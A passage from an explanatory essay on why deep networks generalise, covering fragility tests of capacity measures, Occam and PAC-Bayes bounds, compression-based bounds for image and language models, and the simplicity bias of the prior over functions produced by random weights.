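| Adam | 0.01 | Near 0.1, moving up and down |
| Adam | 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error barely changed between the three versions. A researcher who had tried only one could have drawn a confident conclusion about how the path norm depends on the amount of data, and another using a slightly different optimiser could have concluded the opposite.

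Zhang and Louis suggest an explanation from linear regression, where different training methods can fit the same data with different weights. They describe a family of methods labelled by a number p between 1 and 2. Setting p = 2 gives the weights with the smallest sum of squares, and lower values favour solutions with only a few large weights. A second number, r, sets which norm of the weights is measured, with r = 1 giving the sum of their absolute values. As the training set grows, the norm keeps changing in one direction if r is less than 2(p − 1) and levels off if r is greater. With r = 1, it keeps changing for p = 2 but levels off for p = 1.2. The optimiser and learning rate may affect a deep network's path norm in a similar way, by changing which solution training finds.

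The second test tracks the path norm during training. With SGD, the network fitted all its training images after about 27 passes through the data, and the path norm then declined slowly from around 500. With Adam at the same learning rate, fitting them took about 114 passes, and the path norm rose from about 0.01 early in training to about 1, still climbing after the network had fitted the images. Weights can keep growing because larger scores can reduce the usual loss even when the predicted labels stay the same. If the correct class in a two-class problem leads by a score of 3, the loss is about 0.049, and doubling all the scores reduces it to about 0.0025.

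Zhang and Louis conclude that a valid measure shouldn't drift indefinitely once the training error reaches zero. This is reasonable when the test error has also settled, as it roughly had in these runs. But in grokking, the test error falls by a large amount after the training error reaches zero, so a measure that stayed constant would also be wrong.

### Harder data

The third test increases the number of wrong labels in the training set. This raises test error, so a measure of the generalisation gap should rise too. In a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST with 10,000 training images, the path norm rose or fell depending on the learning rate. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, it was above 10,000 and fell as the researchers corrupted more labels, while at 0.1 it was close to zero and rose. A tenfold change in Adam's learning rate also reversed the trend.

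PAC-Bayes measures react less to the training settings, and many researchers regard them as some of the most reliable. The version that Zhang and Louis examined most closely has the form

√(‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10) / √n,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, σ is the amount of random noise that the weights tolerate, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. They calculated it for ResNet-50 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the same training settings for all three. The actual test errors were clearly different. The error on MNIST was the lowest and fell fastest with more data, and the error on CIFAR-10 fell slowest. But the measure had almost the same value and the same slope on all three datasets, whether they trained with Adam or SGD.

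Jiang and colleagues compared networks trained on the same dataset, so they could not have found this failure. A PAC-Bayes measure scored fairly well in their comparison, which shows that it can distinguish some well-trained CIFAR-10 networks from others, but not that it captures why digits are easier than photographs. That difference is one of the basic observations a formal model should reproduce.

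Zhang and Louis contrast these measures with a bound, explained in a later section, based on the probability that random weights fit the training data. Louis helped to develop this bound, which ranked the three datasets correctly. It ignores how the network was trained, so the optimiser can't affect it. Its stability in the first two tests was therefore guaranteed, and only its success with harder data is evidence in its favour.

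### Changes that leave the function alone

The clearest tests use changes known not to affect a network's predictions. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier lowers any bound proportional to their norm but doesn't change the predicted labels. Dziugaite and colleagues use this example to argue that the norm of a support vector machine isn't a cause of its low error. The training data and the learning method produce both the norm and the error, so the norm can predict the error as long as nobody changes the weights directly.

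Some deep networks have the same symmetry because they rescale the signals after each layer. Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules can produce exactly the same function in such a network at every step, while the weights grow exponentially under one of them. If the relative size of the weights grows by 0.01% per step, it is about 22,000 times as large after 100,000 steps. In experiments on MNIST, the PAC-Bayes measures and path norms rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed nearly flat.

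Another way to test a capacity measure is to shuffle pixels. A fully connected network treats all pixels alike, so shuffling every training and test image in the same way leaves its task unchanged. If the training and test images are shuffled differently, it can do no better than chance on the test images. Zhang and Louis found that the network's error stayed at about 3% in the first case and rose to nearly 50% in the second. With different shuffles, the path norm ranged from 0.1 to 6.6 depending on the optimiser and the stopping rule, so it was sometimes lower than for a network that had learned the task. For a convolutional network, even using the same shuffle for every image makes the task harder, because it separates neighbouring pixels. Researchers therefore have to work out which changes are harmless for each architecture.

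Zhang and Louis compared many measures on pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. Within a pair, the PAC-Bayes measure above typically differed by a factor of about 1.7, the size of the weights by about 2.4, and the spectral-norm bound by about 10^28. Much of the variation came from changes in the training settings, beyond what different random starting weights would cause.

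Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that a measure should respond to the optimiser, since the optimiser influences which function the network learns. They agree that it should when the function changes, but point out that many measures also respond when the predictions stay the same. Another objection is that fragility is a fault of crude measures, and that better ones adjust for the scale of the weights. Zhang and Louis's own figures partly support this, since a PAC-Bayes measure that scales the noise to the size of each weight typically differed by only about 9% within a pair. They reply that even improved measures can show different trends after small changes in training, so researchers who propose a new measure should publish its results on such tests.

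A stable measure can still predict generalisation poorly. The number of weights doesn't change between two training runs, so it passes every stability test, yet it was negatively correlated with the generalisation gap in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

### Comparing slopes

A measure can also predict the direction of every change correctly and still be badly wrong about its size. Rank correlation does not detect this error because it depends only on the order of the values. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) uses the rank and information scores from Jiang and colleagues, but adds the coefficient of determination, which depends on how closely the actual values follow a fitted relationship.

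Many complexity measures, like the PAC-Bayes formula above, contain a factor of 1/√n, so they fall as the training set grows unless the rest of the formula grows just as fast. This may be part of the reason why most measures passed Dziugaite and colleagues' test for training-set size. A harder test is to change only the number of examples, plot the measure and the test error on logarithmic axes, and compare the slopes on several datasets. A measure that falls as n^(−0.5) on every dataset can correctly predict whether the test error rises or falls every time and still fail this test. If the test error on a hard dataset falls only as n^(−0.1), 100 times as much data reduces it by 37%, but the measure predicts a fall of 90%.

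## Priors based on description length

The unweighted union bound gives a network with a million 32-bit weights an error limit of 44,000%, because the limit depends on how many functions the network could compute. The limit would be the same even if training always produced a function that fits into a few lines of code. A prior that favours short descriptions gives such a function a much lower limit, and gives a higher limit to functions that only a huge table can describe.

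### The Occam bound

A function whose true error is above ε gets all n training examples right with a probability of at most e^(−εn). The unweighted bound uses the same ε for every function. We can instead give each function h its own limit ε(h), chosen so that

e^(−ε(h)n) = P(h) × δ,

where P is a prior over functions that we choose before seeing the training data, and δ is the failure rate we are willing to accept. The values of P(h) add up to at most 1. By the union bound, the chance that any function fits all the examples despite a true error above its own limit is therefore at most δ.

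Now let P(h) be 2^(−K), where K is the number of bits in the description of h. (These values add up to at most 1 if no description is the beginning of another, as with telephone numbers.) Solving for ε(h) gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, a function that fits all n examples and has a K-bit description has a true error of at most

(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Suppose a network fits 50,000 examples and we can describe the function it computes in 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. With δ = 0.05, the limit on its error rate on new examples is (13,863 + 3)/50,000, or about 28%. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit is the same for a million weights as for a billion.

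Wilson proves a version of the bound for functions that make some training mistakes, in which the gap between true and training error is at most the square root of (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n). In the same example this bound is about 37 percentage points, so the guarantee is weaker than for a function that fits the training data perfectly.

Unlike Rademacher complexity, the Occam bound gives different results for true and random labels. Nearly every random labelling of 50,000 photographs with ten classes takes about 166,000 bits to describe, or 3.32 bits per label. A function that fits such labels needs a description at least about that long, so the bound on its error rate is at least about 230%. A function that fits the true labels can have a much shorter description, which gives a smaller bound.

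### The universal prior and points on a line

The bound does not specify the language of the descriptions. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed using computer programs. A universal computer is one that can run any program. If it reads its program from a series of coin tosses, the chance that the tosses begin with a particular K-bit program is 2^(−K). The universal prior gives each function the total probability of all the programs that compute it.

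A co-author of the counting-arguments essay objected that this prior is no longer indifferent, because halving the probability with each bit assumes that short programs are more likely. Hubinger replied that the halving follows from making 0 and 1 equally likely at every bit. The bits are uniformly distributed, but the resulting distribution over functions also depends on the decision to read them as a program.

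Hubinger set an exercise to show how this prior changes a counting argument. Suppose the training examples are points on a straight line, and somebody argues that a learner with a universal prior will memorise them. They reason that there is only one way to implement the line but many ways to memorise the points, because a function that memorises them can do anything elsewhere, so memorising has more total probability.

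Belrose and Pope would reject inferring a probability from the number of ways to implement something. Hubinger accepts that inference but rejects the claim that there is only one way to implement the line. Many different programs draw it, and any of them can also contain comments or other bits that do nothing.

To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose there are 120 possible inputs, 20 of which are training points, and every number takes 30 bits. We count strings that are 10,000 bits long.

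- A program for the line needs 40 bits of code and 60 bits for the slope and intercept. The other 9,900 bits are free, so 2^9,900 strings draw the line.
- A lookup table needs 40 bits of code and 3,600 bits for its 120 values, so 2^6,360 strings contain any given table. The 100 values outside the training set can be anything, so 2^3,000 different tables fit the training points. Together they account for 2^9,360 strings.

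The line is therefore 2^540 times as probable as all the tables combined, whereas counting every function equally would make it one possibility among 2^3,000. Each bit of freedom outside the training set doubles the number of tables but halves the number of strings for each one, so the tables' total probability depends only on the bits needed to store the training points. With two training points, the line and the tables are equally probable, as they should be, because any two points lie on a line. Each further point on the line multiplies the odds in its favour by 2^30, or about a billion.

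### Running time, language and simple targets

The exercise shows that a counting argument can predict generalisation, but not that SGD behaves like the universal prior. Belrose's objection that a network has a fixed size and running time still applies. The universal prior ignores running time, so it gives a high probability to the function that returns the x-th digit of π, which a short program can compute. A small network performs the same few rounds of arithmetic on every input, so there may be no setting of its weights that computes this function for large x.

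A "speed prior" penalises a program's running time as well as its length. One commenter on the essay argued that larger networks have room for longer computations, so running time should matter less for them and program length should matter more, but offered no supporting measurements.

These objections concern the universal prior as a description of training. They don't affect the Occam bound, which uses the prior only to divide up the failure rate δ. As Wilson points out, the bound holds even if the network's inductive biases are quite different from the prior, though it will then be looser. But the bound doesn't predict what training will find. We can calculate it only after training the network and measuring how far we can compress it.

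The length of a program also depends on the programming language. For any two universal languages, the shortest descriptions of a function differ by at most the length of a compiler, a program that translates one language into the other. Wilson estimates that this is at most on the order of kilobytes, which is negligible beside a dataset of several terabytes. But many experiments on generalisation use small datasets, and with 50,000 examples, one additional kilobyte raises the Occam bound by 11 percentage points. The language must also be chosen in advance, because someone who had already seen the training labels could design a language in which a table of them takes a single bit.

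A preference for short descriptions helps only if some short description fits the data. If none does, the Occam bound still holds, but any function that fits the training set will have a large K, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. We can therefore check the assumption that the data are simple by compressing a trained network.

The proof works for any prior chosen in advance, even one that gives half its probability to a single bizarre lookup table. Short descriptions are useful because they happen to fit real data, and the theorem doesn't explain why they do, although it seems to supply the link between an individual function's simplicity and good generalisation that Sterkenburg and colleagues found missing. Wilson cites Goldblum and colleagues, who found that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that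 produces an object).

### The PAC-Bayes theorem

Weights rarely need to be exact. If a weight can lie anywhere between 0.30 and 0.32 without affecting the training error, storing it to 32 bits wastes most of them. The PAC-Bayes theorem, which David McAllester introduced in 1999, takes advantage of this by replacing a single setting of the weights with a distribution Q over many settings. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".)

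Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use the following version. Choose a prior P over the weights before seeing the n training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

kl(q‖p) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1),

where q is the training error and p the true error, both averaged over weights drawn from Q.

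KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P. If P is uniform between −1 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0.30 and 0.32, it is ln 100, which is about 4.6, or 6.6 bits. The left-hand side is the same measure applied to two error rates:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If q is zero and p is small, this is approximately p. If Q contains only one function with a K-bit description, KL(Q‖P) is K ln 2, and the theorem gives almost the same limit as the Occam bound.

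Dziugaite and Roy trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They centred the prior on each network's random starting weights, which don't depend on the data. They then started from the trained weights and searched for a bell-shaped distribution Q with the lowest bound. A wider Q has a smaller divergence from the prior but makes more training mistakes. These are some of their results:

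| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, trained network | Test error, weights drawn from Q | Upper limit from PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Three of 600 units | 1.19 million | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2.38 million | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 135% |

For the first network, KL(Q‖P) was 5,144, which makes the right-hand side of the inequality about 0.094. With a training error of 2.8% under Q, kl(q‖p) reaches that value at a true error of 16.1%, which is therefore the upper bound. The divergence is about 7,400 bits, whereas storing all the weights at 32 bits each would take 15 million bits.

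As far as Dziugaite and Roy knew, these were the first non-vacuous limits for trained networks with far more weights than training examples. The limits are also lower for true labels than for random ones. But they are several times higher than the test error, and they rise with the size of the network while the test error stays the same or falls. The network with three hidden layers had the lowest test error and one of the highest limits. Dziugaite and Roy suggest that the true limits for large networks may be lower, because their calculation ignores the many weight settings that compute the same function.

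### Compressed image classifiers

A more direct way to get a short description is to compress the network. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used a standard procedure for training and compressing networks, and gave an upper bound of 96.5% on the ImageNet error rate, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. The paper calls its bounds "far from tight".

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compress networks much further. They start from random weights and let training move them only along a limited number of random directions, so a short list of coefficients determines all the weights. They then round each coefficient to one of a few values and give the more common values shorter codes. For example, 1,000 coefficients with seven possible values and an average of 2 bits each take about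 2,200 bits, including the codebook. With 60,000 training images, this adds about 2.5 percentage points to the limit for a network that makes no training mistakes.

They calculated limits with two kinds of prior, all at 95% confidence:

| Dataset | Prior chosen without the training data | Prior learned from part of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.8% | 10.1% |
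| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The 16.6% limit that Wilson cites for CIFAR-10 comes from the last column. Lotfi and colleagues, who include Wilson, argue that such limits don't explain generalisation. They first train a network on part of the data and centre the prior on the result, then use the remaining data to calculate the limit. Searching for the lowest limit in this second stage usually leaves the network almost unchanged, so the calculation amounts to measuring its error on held-out examples. Nearly all the learning happens in the first stage, which the limit doesn't cover. The relevant figure for explaining generalisation on CIFAR-10 is therefore 58.2%.

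Even the looser limits reproduce several observations that a formal model should match. They rank MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network with 500,000 weights is easier to compress than a fully connected one of the same size, and has a lower limit. Shuffling the pixels removes this advantage. With shuffled labels, every limit is 100%, because a network that fits them takes more space to store than the training data.

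Lotfi and colleagues also compared SGD with gradient descent on the whole training set at every step. The limits were 11.55% and 11.20% on MNIST, and 74.7% and 75.3% for a larger network on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the randomness of SGD isn't needed to explain generalisation, and the similar limits support this for the compressed networks they tested.

Starting from a network trained on another task can lower the limit. With a network trained on ImageNet, the limit on CIFAR-10 error fell from 58.2% to 35.1%. The guarantee is valid because the prior uses no CIFAR-10 images, but it covers only what the network learned from CIFAR-10 after its ImageNet training.

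### Language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extended compression bounds to language models. Its method, SubLoRA, restricts training in two ways. It uses LoRA, which changes a network's large weight matrices only by adding products of much smaller ones, and it lets those smaller matrices vary only along a few random directions. LoRA alone gave a vacuous bound on the error in predicting the next token, while SubLoRA gave a non-vacuous one.

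These bounds treat each document as one training example, since the tokens within a document aren't independent. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens instead. This makes a large difference because the bound depends on the ratio of K to n. If ten million documents contain 1,000 tokens each, n rises from ten million to ten billion, so a description 1,000 times as long gives the same ratio. The model can therefore be compressed less.

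According to Wilson, these methods now give non-vacuous bounds for language models with billions of weights. He cites *Larger Language Models Provably Generalize Better* (Marc Finzi et al., 2025) as showing that such bounds are consistent with the Chinchilla law.

### Whether these bounds explain generalisation

Wilson argues from these results that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had proposed that a good measure of generalisation must differ between real and randomised data, and said that no precise measure was yet known under which large networks are simple. Wilson replies that PAC-Bayes and Occam bounds do differ in this way, and that large networks are simple when measured by their compressed size. In his view, a flexible model, neural network or not, generalises when it is also biased towards compressible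 solutions.

Wilson also uses this to explain why more weights can help. He says that, after training, larger networks can often be stored in less memory than smaller ones. When test error falls for the second time in double descent, training error is already close to zero and can't explain the improvement, but the networks become more compressible as they grow. He accepts that nobody fully understands why larger networks are more compressible.

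The evidence on how the bounds change with network size is mixed. Wilson cites the 2022 compression paper among those in which bounds fall as networks grow. But Lotfi and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that its bounds are generally tighter for networks with fewer weights, although larger networks tend to generalise better. They suggest that better compression might reverse this pattern in the bounds.

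Zhang and Louis describe the compression bound of Lotfi and colleagues as the tightest available. They applied their fragility tests to it and criticised both of its terms. The first term, the compressed network's training error, was large and rose towards that network's test error as the researchers added training data. The bound was therefore close to the test error mainly because the compressed network already made many mistakes on the training data.

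The file sizes that Lotfi and colleagues report support this criticism. Their best MNIST network is 0.38 kilobytes. If it had classified all 60,000 training digits correctly, the Occam bound on its error would have been below 4%, so the rest of the reported 11.6% bound must come from training mistakes. On ImageNet, a 46.3-kilobyte network that classified a million training images correctly would have a bound below 27%. The actual bound was about 94%, so the compressed network must have misclassified a large share of its training images.

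The second term is a complexity penalty that depends on the divergence KL(Q‖P). Zhang and Louis found that this divergence stayed almost constant as the training set grew, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The penalty therefore falls at the same rate on both datasets, although the test error doesn't.

Part of this result may come from how Zhang and Louis ran the test. They report results for particular numbers of coefficients, and the number of coefficients largely determines the compressed size. Lotfi and colleagues choose the number separately for each dataset, which lets the size grow with the difficulty of the task. A fairer test of the complexity term would repeat this choice at every training-set size, though the criticism of the training error would still apply.

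Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization*, make a related objection, that compression bounds apply to the compressed network and not to the original trained network. Wilson answers that networks trained along a limited number of directions often perform nearly as well as ordinary ones, and that the newest bounds for language models don't rely on this kind of compression.

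His answer is weaker for the image classifiers in the table above. The compressed networks with the best limits don't fit every training image, so a guarantee for them doesn't explain how a network can interpolate and still generalise. This matters less for large language models, which don't interpolate their training text even before compression.

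## The distribution of functions produced by random weights

Many settings of a network's weights produce the same function, and Dziugaite and Roy suspected that their limits for large networks were too high because the calculation ignored this. One way to account for it is to draw all the weights at random many times and record which function the network computes each time. The proportion of draws that give each function is a prior over functions, which depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

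### A unit with two inputs

Take a single threshold unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. There are four possible inputs, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible functions. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the probabilities are:

| Functions | How many | Probability of each |
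|---|---|---|
| Always 0; always 1 | 2 | 27.7% |
| Copy one input; reverse one input | 4 | 4.8% |
| OR and its opposite | 2 | 4.2% |
| One input is 1 and the other is 0, in a fixed order; the opposites of these | 4 | 3.5% |
| AND and its opposite | 2 | 1.5% |
| XOR (exactly one input is 1) and its opposite | 2 | 0 |

If every function were equally likely, each would have a probability of 6.25%. The width of the bell curve doesn't affect the probabilities, because multiplying w₁, w₂ and b by the same positive number never changes the output.

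XOR never appears because no weights can produce it. The unit would have to output 1 when only one input is 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b would both be positive, and so would their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. It would also have to output 0 when both inputs are 0, so b could not be positive. Subtracting b from the sum would therefore leave w₁ + w₂ + b positive, and the unit would output 1 when both inputs are 1, where XOR requires 0.

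### Random networks with seven inputs

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) ran the same kind of experiment on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one binary output. The hidden units were ReLUs, which turn negative values into zero. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so we can write each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, such functions, and the network can compute almost all of them.

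The researchers drew up to ten billion settings of the weights. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice in that many draws would be less than 1 in 10^18. In fact, some functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of the function at rank r was close to

1 / (88.7 × r),

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. They didn't adjust anything in this formula to fit the data. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%, and if it holds all the way down to the last function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws can't measure probabilities much below 10^(−10). Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect on the curve.

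Every function with a high probability also had low complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated a function's complexity using Lempel-Ziv compression, which splits the string of outputs into segments and stores the new ones in a dictionary. A repetitive string needs only a small dictionary, so it has low complexity.

They then trained the network on targets of varying complexity. Its error on unseen inputs rose with the complexity of the target, and on completely random targets the network did no better than a learner that picks uniformly among the functions that fit the training data.

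### An upper limit on each function's probability

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this pattern with an inequality that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(c − aK(f)).

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K(f) is its estimated complexity. The constants a and c depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the limit on P(f). The same inequality describes some very different maps, such as the one from an RNA sequence to the shape it folds into.

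The inequality assumes that the map is non-linear and has many possible outputs, and that there are many more inputs (here, weight settings) than outputs (here, functions). It also assumes that the map doesn't mainly produce strings like the digits of π, which have a short program but look random to a compression algorithm. The map must also be simple compared with its typical outputs, which is plausible for large networks. A program that reads in the weights and evaluates the network hardly gets longer as the number of the network's binary inputs, n, grows, while a typical function of those inputs takes 2^n bits to describe. For the small network, which has seven inputs, a typical function takes only 128 bits, which is probably shorter than the program, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem.

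The inequality gives only an upper limit on each function's probability, so it doesn't imply that every simple function is likely. XOR has a very short description, but its probability in the two-input example is zero. AND is as easy to describe as OR, but only about a third as likely. Dingle and colleagues showed that the probability of a randomly drawn output is usually close to its limit on a logarithmic scale. But random draws mostly return probable functions, so many simple functions could still have probabilities far below their limits. The theory also doesn't prove that the probabilities vary, only that if they do, the complex functions must be the improbable ones.

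### The probability of fitting the training set

Valle Pérez and colleagues also used this prior to calculate a limit on test error. Let P(S) be the total prior probability of the functions that fit all n training examples. Discarding the other functions and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives the distribution Q(f) = P(f)/P(S).

The PAC-Bayes theorem limits the true error using the divergence of Q from P, which is the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over functions drawn from Q. The ratio Q(f)/P(f) is 1/P(S) for every remaining function, so the divergence is simply ln(1/P(S)). All of these functions have zero training error, which reduces the other side of the theorem to −ln(1 − ε), where ε is their average true error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

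−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1).

The key quantity is P(S), the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood.

Suppose there are 10,000 training images in two classes, and δ is 0.05. If all functions are equally likely, P(S) is 2^(−10,000), or about 10^(−3,010), and the limit on the error is 50.1%, which is no better than guessing. If random weights fit the images with a probability of 10^(−620), the limit is 13.4%. Good generalisation can therefore be implied even when random weights are extremely unlikely to fit the training set, as long as they are much more likely to fit it than a function chosen uniformly. Random labels almost never meet this condition, because the probabilities of the 2^10,000 possible labellings add up to one, so only a tiny fraction of them can be far above 10^(−3,010).

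A probability of 10^(−620) is too small to measure by drawing weights and counting successes, so Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated the random network by a Gaussian process. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the architecture determines how strongly the outputs for two inputs are correlated. P(S) is then the probability that all the outputs fall on the correct side of zero, which can be approximated well numerically.

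They compared the limits with the errors of trained networks on 10,000 images from each dataset, with the ten classes merged into two:

| Network | MNIST, error and limit | Fashion-MNIST, error and limit | CIFAR-10, error and limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.3%, 13.4% | 7.1%, 17.5% | 32.0%, 48.5% |
| Fully connected | 3.1%, 16.9% | 7.0%, 18.8% | 34.1%, 51.8% |

The limits ranked the datasets in the right order and rose as the researchers corrupted more of the labels. But on CIFAR-10, the limit for the fully connected network was above the 50.1% that a uniform count would give, so it can't explain why the network got two thirds of the new images right.

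The limits also depend on the spread of the random weights, which the researchers had to choose. For the fully connected network they used a spread of 10. With a spread of 1, the limit was higher for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST, although MNIST is easier. The spread they measured in trained networks was roughly a tenth of what they had assumed, and using the measured values pushed the limits above 50% at every level of label noise. This weakens the evidence, because a prior with an adjustable spread is easier to fit to known results than one taken directly from the engineer's code.

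### Tests on larger networks

Valle-Pérez and Louis later tested a stronger version of the bound, which holds for nearly every function drawn from Q and not only on average. They used five image datasets and 19 architectures, including well-known image classifiers such as ResNet-50. They trained each of the 95 combinations on a range of training-set sizes, for a total of more than 1,000 experiments.

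By their own assessment, the bound met four of their seven conditions for a theory of test error. It followed the changes in error across datasets, training-set sizes and architectures, including the difference between averaging neighbouring pixels and taking their maximum. Its values were also reasonably close to the true errors. They describe the results on ease of computation and rigour as promising but not conclusive. The remaining condition, predicting the effect of the training procedure, is beyond the bound's scope.

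The bound's success with training-set size is more impressive than that of measures with a built-in factor of 1/√n, because its slope can differ between datasets. To see why, suppose we add the training examples one at a time and keep only the weight settings that have fitted every example so far. If a proportion εᵢ of these settings get the next example wrong, a proportion 1 − εᵢ remain. P(S) is the product of the 1 − εᵢ terms, so when the errors are small, ln(1/P(S)) is roughly their sum, and dividing by n gives the average error along the learning curve.

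If the error falls as n^(−α), with α below 1, this average falls with the same exponent and is larger than the final error by a factor of 1/(1 − α), which is 2 for α = 0.5. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove a more careful result of this kind, that the bound is optimal up to a constant factor for large training sets if the learning curve follows a power law. In the table above, the bound for the convolutional network on MNIST is almost six times the error. One possible reason is that a few difficult images, which nearly all the surviving settings get wrong, can each reduce P(S) by a large factor.

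When Zhang and Louis tested the bound on ResNet-50, it also reproduced the differences in slope between MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Because the calculation uses no information about training, the bound can't reflect the choice of optimiser. It also leaves out feature learning, in which training changes how a network represents its inputs. The Gaussian process fixes in advance how similar any two images are, whereas a trained network can learn to treat two very different pictures of dogs as alike. Zhang and Louis note that feature learning can be crucial to the slope of the learning curve on some datasets.

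### Weakening the preference for simple functions

If a bias towards simple functions makes networks generalise, weakening it should make them generalise worse. This was hard to test because the prior of a ReLU network hardly changes when researchers alter the distribution of its weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, instead used tanh units, which squeeze every number into the range from −1 to 1. When the random weights of a deep tanh network are small, two similar inputs become more alike from one layer to the next. When the weights are large enough, the network enters what physicists call the chaotic regime, where small differences grow at each layer and nearly identical inputs can produce unrelated outputs.

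The researchers built networks with seven binary inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units, and varied the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it made no mistakes on them, then tested it on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with a standard deviation of 8 had much higher test error than those with a standard deviation of 1. On very complex targets, both did badly.

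The network with the larger weights was still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gave the simplest ones about 10^25 times the average probability. This bias was too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions, since the number with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and random weights produce every level of complexity about equally often. This was approximately true for the network with a standard deviation of 1.

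Suppose instead that a function's probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K). A function with complexity 20 is then about 10^24 times as probable as one with complexity 120. But there are 2^100 times as many functions with complexity 120, so a random draw is about a million times as likely to have complexity 120 as complexity 20. A network with this prior would usually overfit, even though each simple function is far more probable than each complex one.

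Mingard and colleagues also compared three learners restricted to functions below a maximum complexity. As the maximum rose above the target's complexity, the error of a learner that picked uniformly among the functions that fit the training data grew steadily. The error of the network with a standard deviation of 1 hardly changed, so the ability to compute complex functions did almost no harm with the right prior. This is why bounds based on capacity alone are misleading.

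Fully connected tanh networks also had higher error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as the spread of their starting weights or their number of layers increased. Both changes made random networks produce more complex functions. These datasets are too large for the full calculation, so the evidence here shows only that complexity and error rose together.

This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation across unrelated networks would be, because the researchers changed the prior while keeping the data, architecture and training method fixed. But larger initial weights also change where SGD starts and the gradients it follows, and either change could have made the networks generalise worse.

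A calculation that doesn't involve training helps to rule this out. A function that is wrong on 10% of all inputs has a chance of 0.9^64, or about 1 in 850, of fitting 64 random training examples. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training set. This predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions found in 1,000 training runs, for both networks and several targets and training-set sizes. Differences in the prior were therefore enough to account for most of the effect. Mingard and colleagues couldn't test a much stronger bias towards simplicity, because they found no way to produce one.

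### The activation function sets the preferred complexity

Some tasks need complex functions, and on these a weaker preference for simplicity should help. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing the activation function, the non-linear step that each unit applies. They began with random networks that take two numbers as input, so they could display each function as a greyscale image. ReLU networks nearly always produced smooth images, whatever the depth of the network and the size of its weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, the images became much more complex as the weights or the number of layers increased.

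Other parts of the design also affected complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept the functions simple even in deep networks. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together, as transformers do, made the functions more complex. Layer width had no effect. The researchers found similar effects in untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They generated fairly repetitive text with the usual activation function and less repetitive text with tanh or sine.

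They then trained networks on a task with adjustable difficulty. Each input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on whether the sum's remainder after division by M was at most M/2. With a smaller M, the label changes more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks generalised when M was 10. When M was 7 or 4, they could still fit the training data perfectly but failed on new examples.

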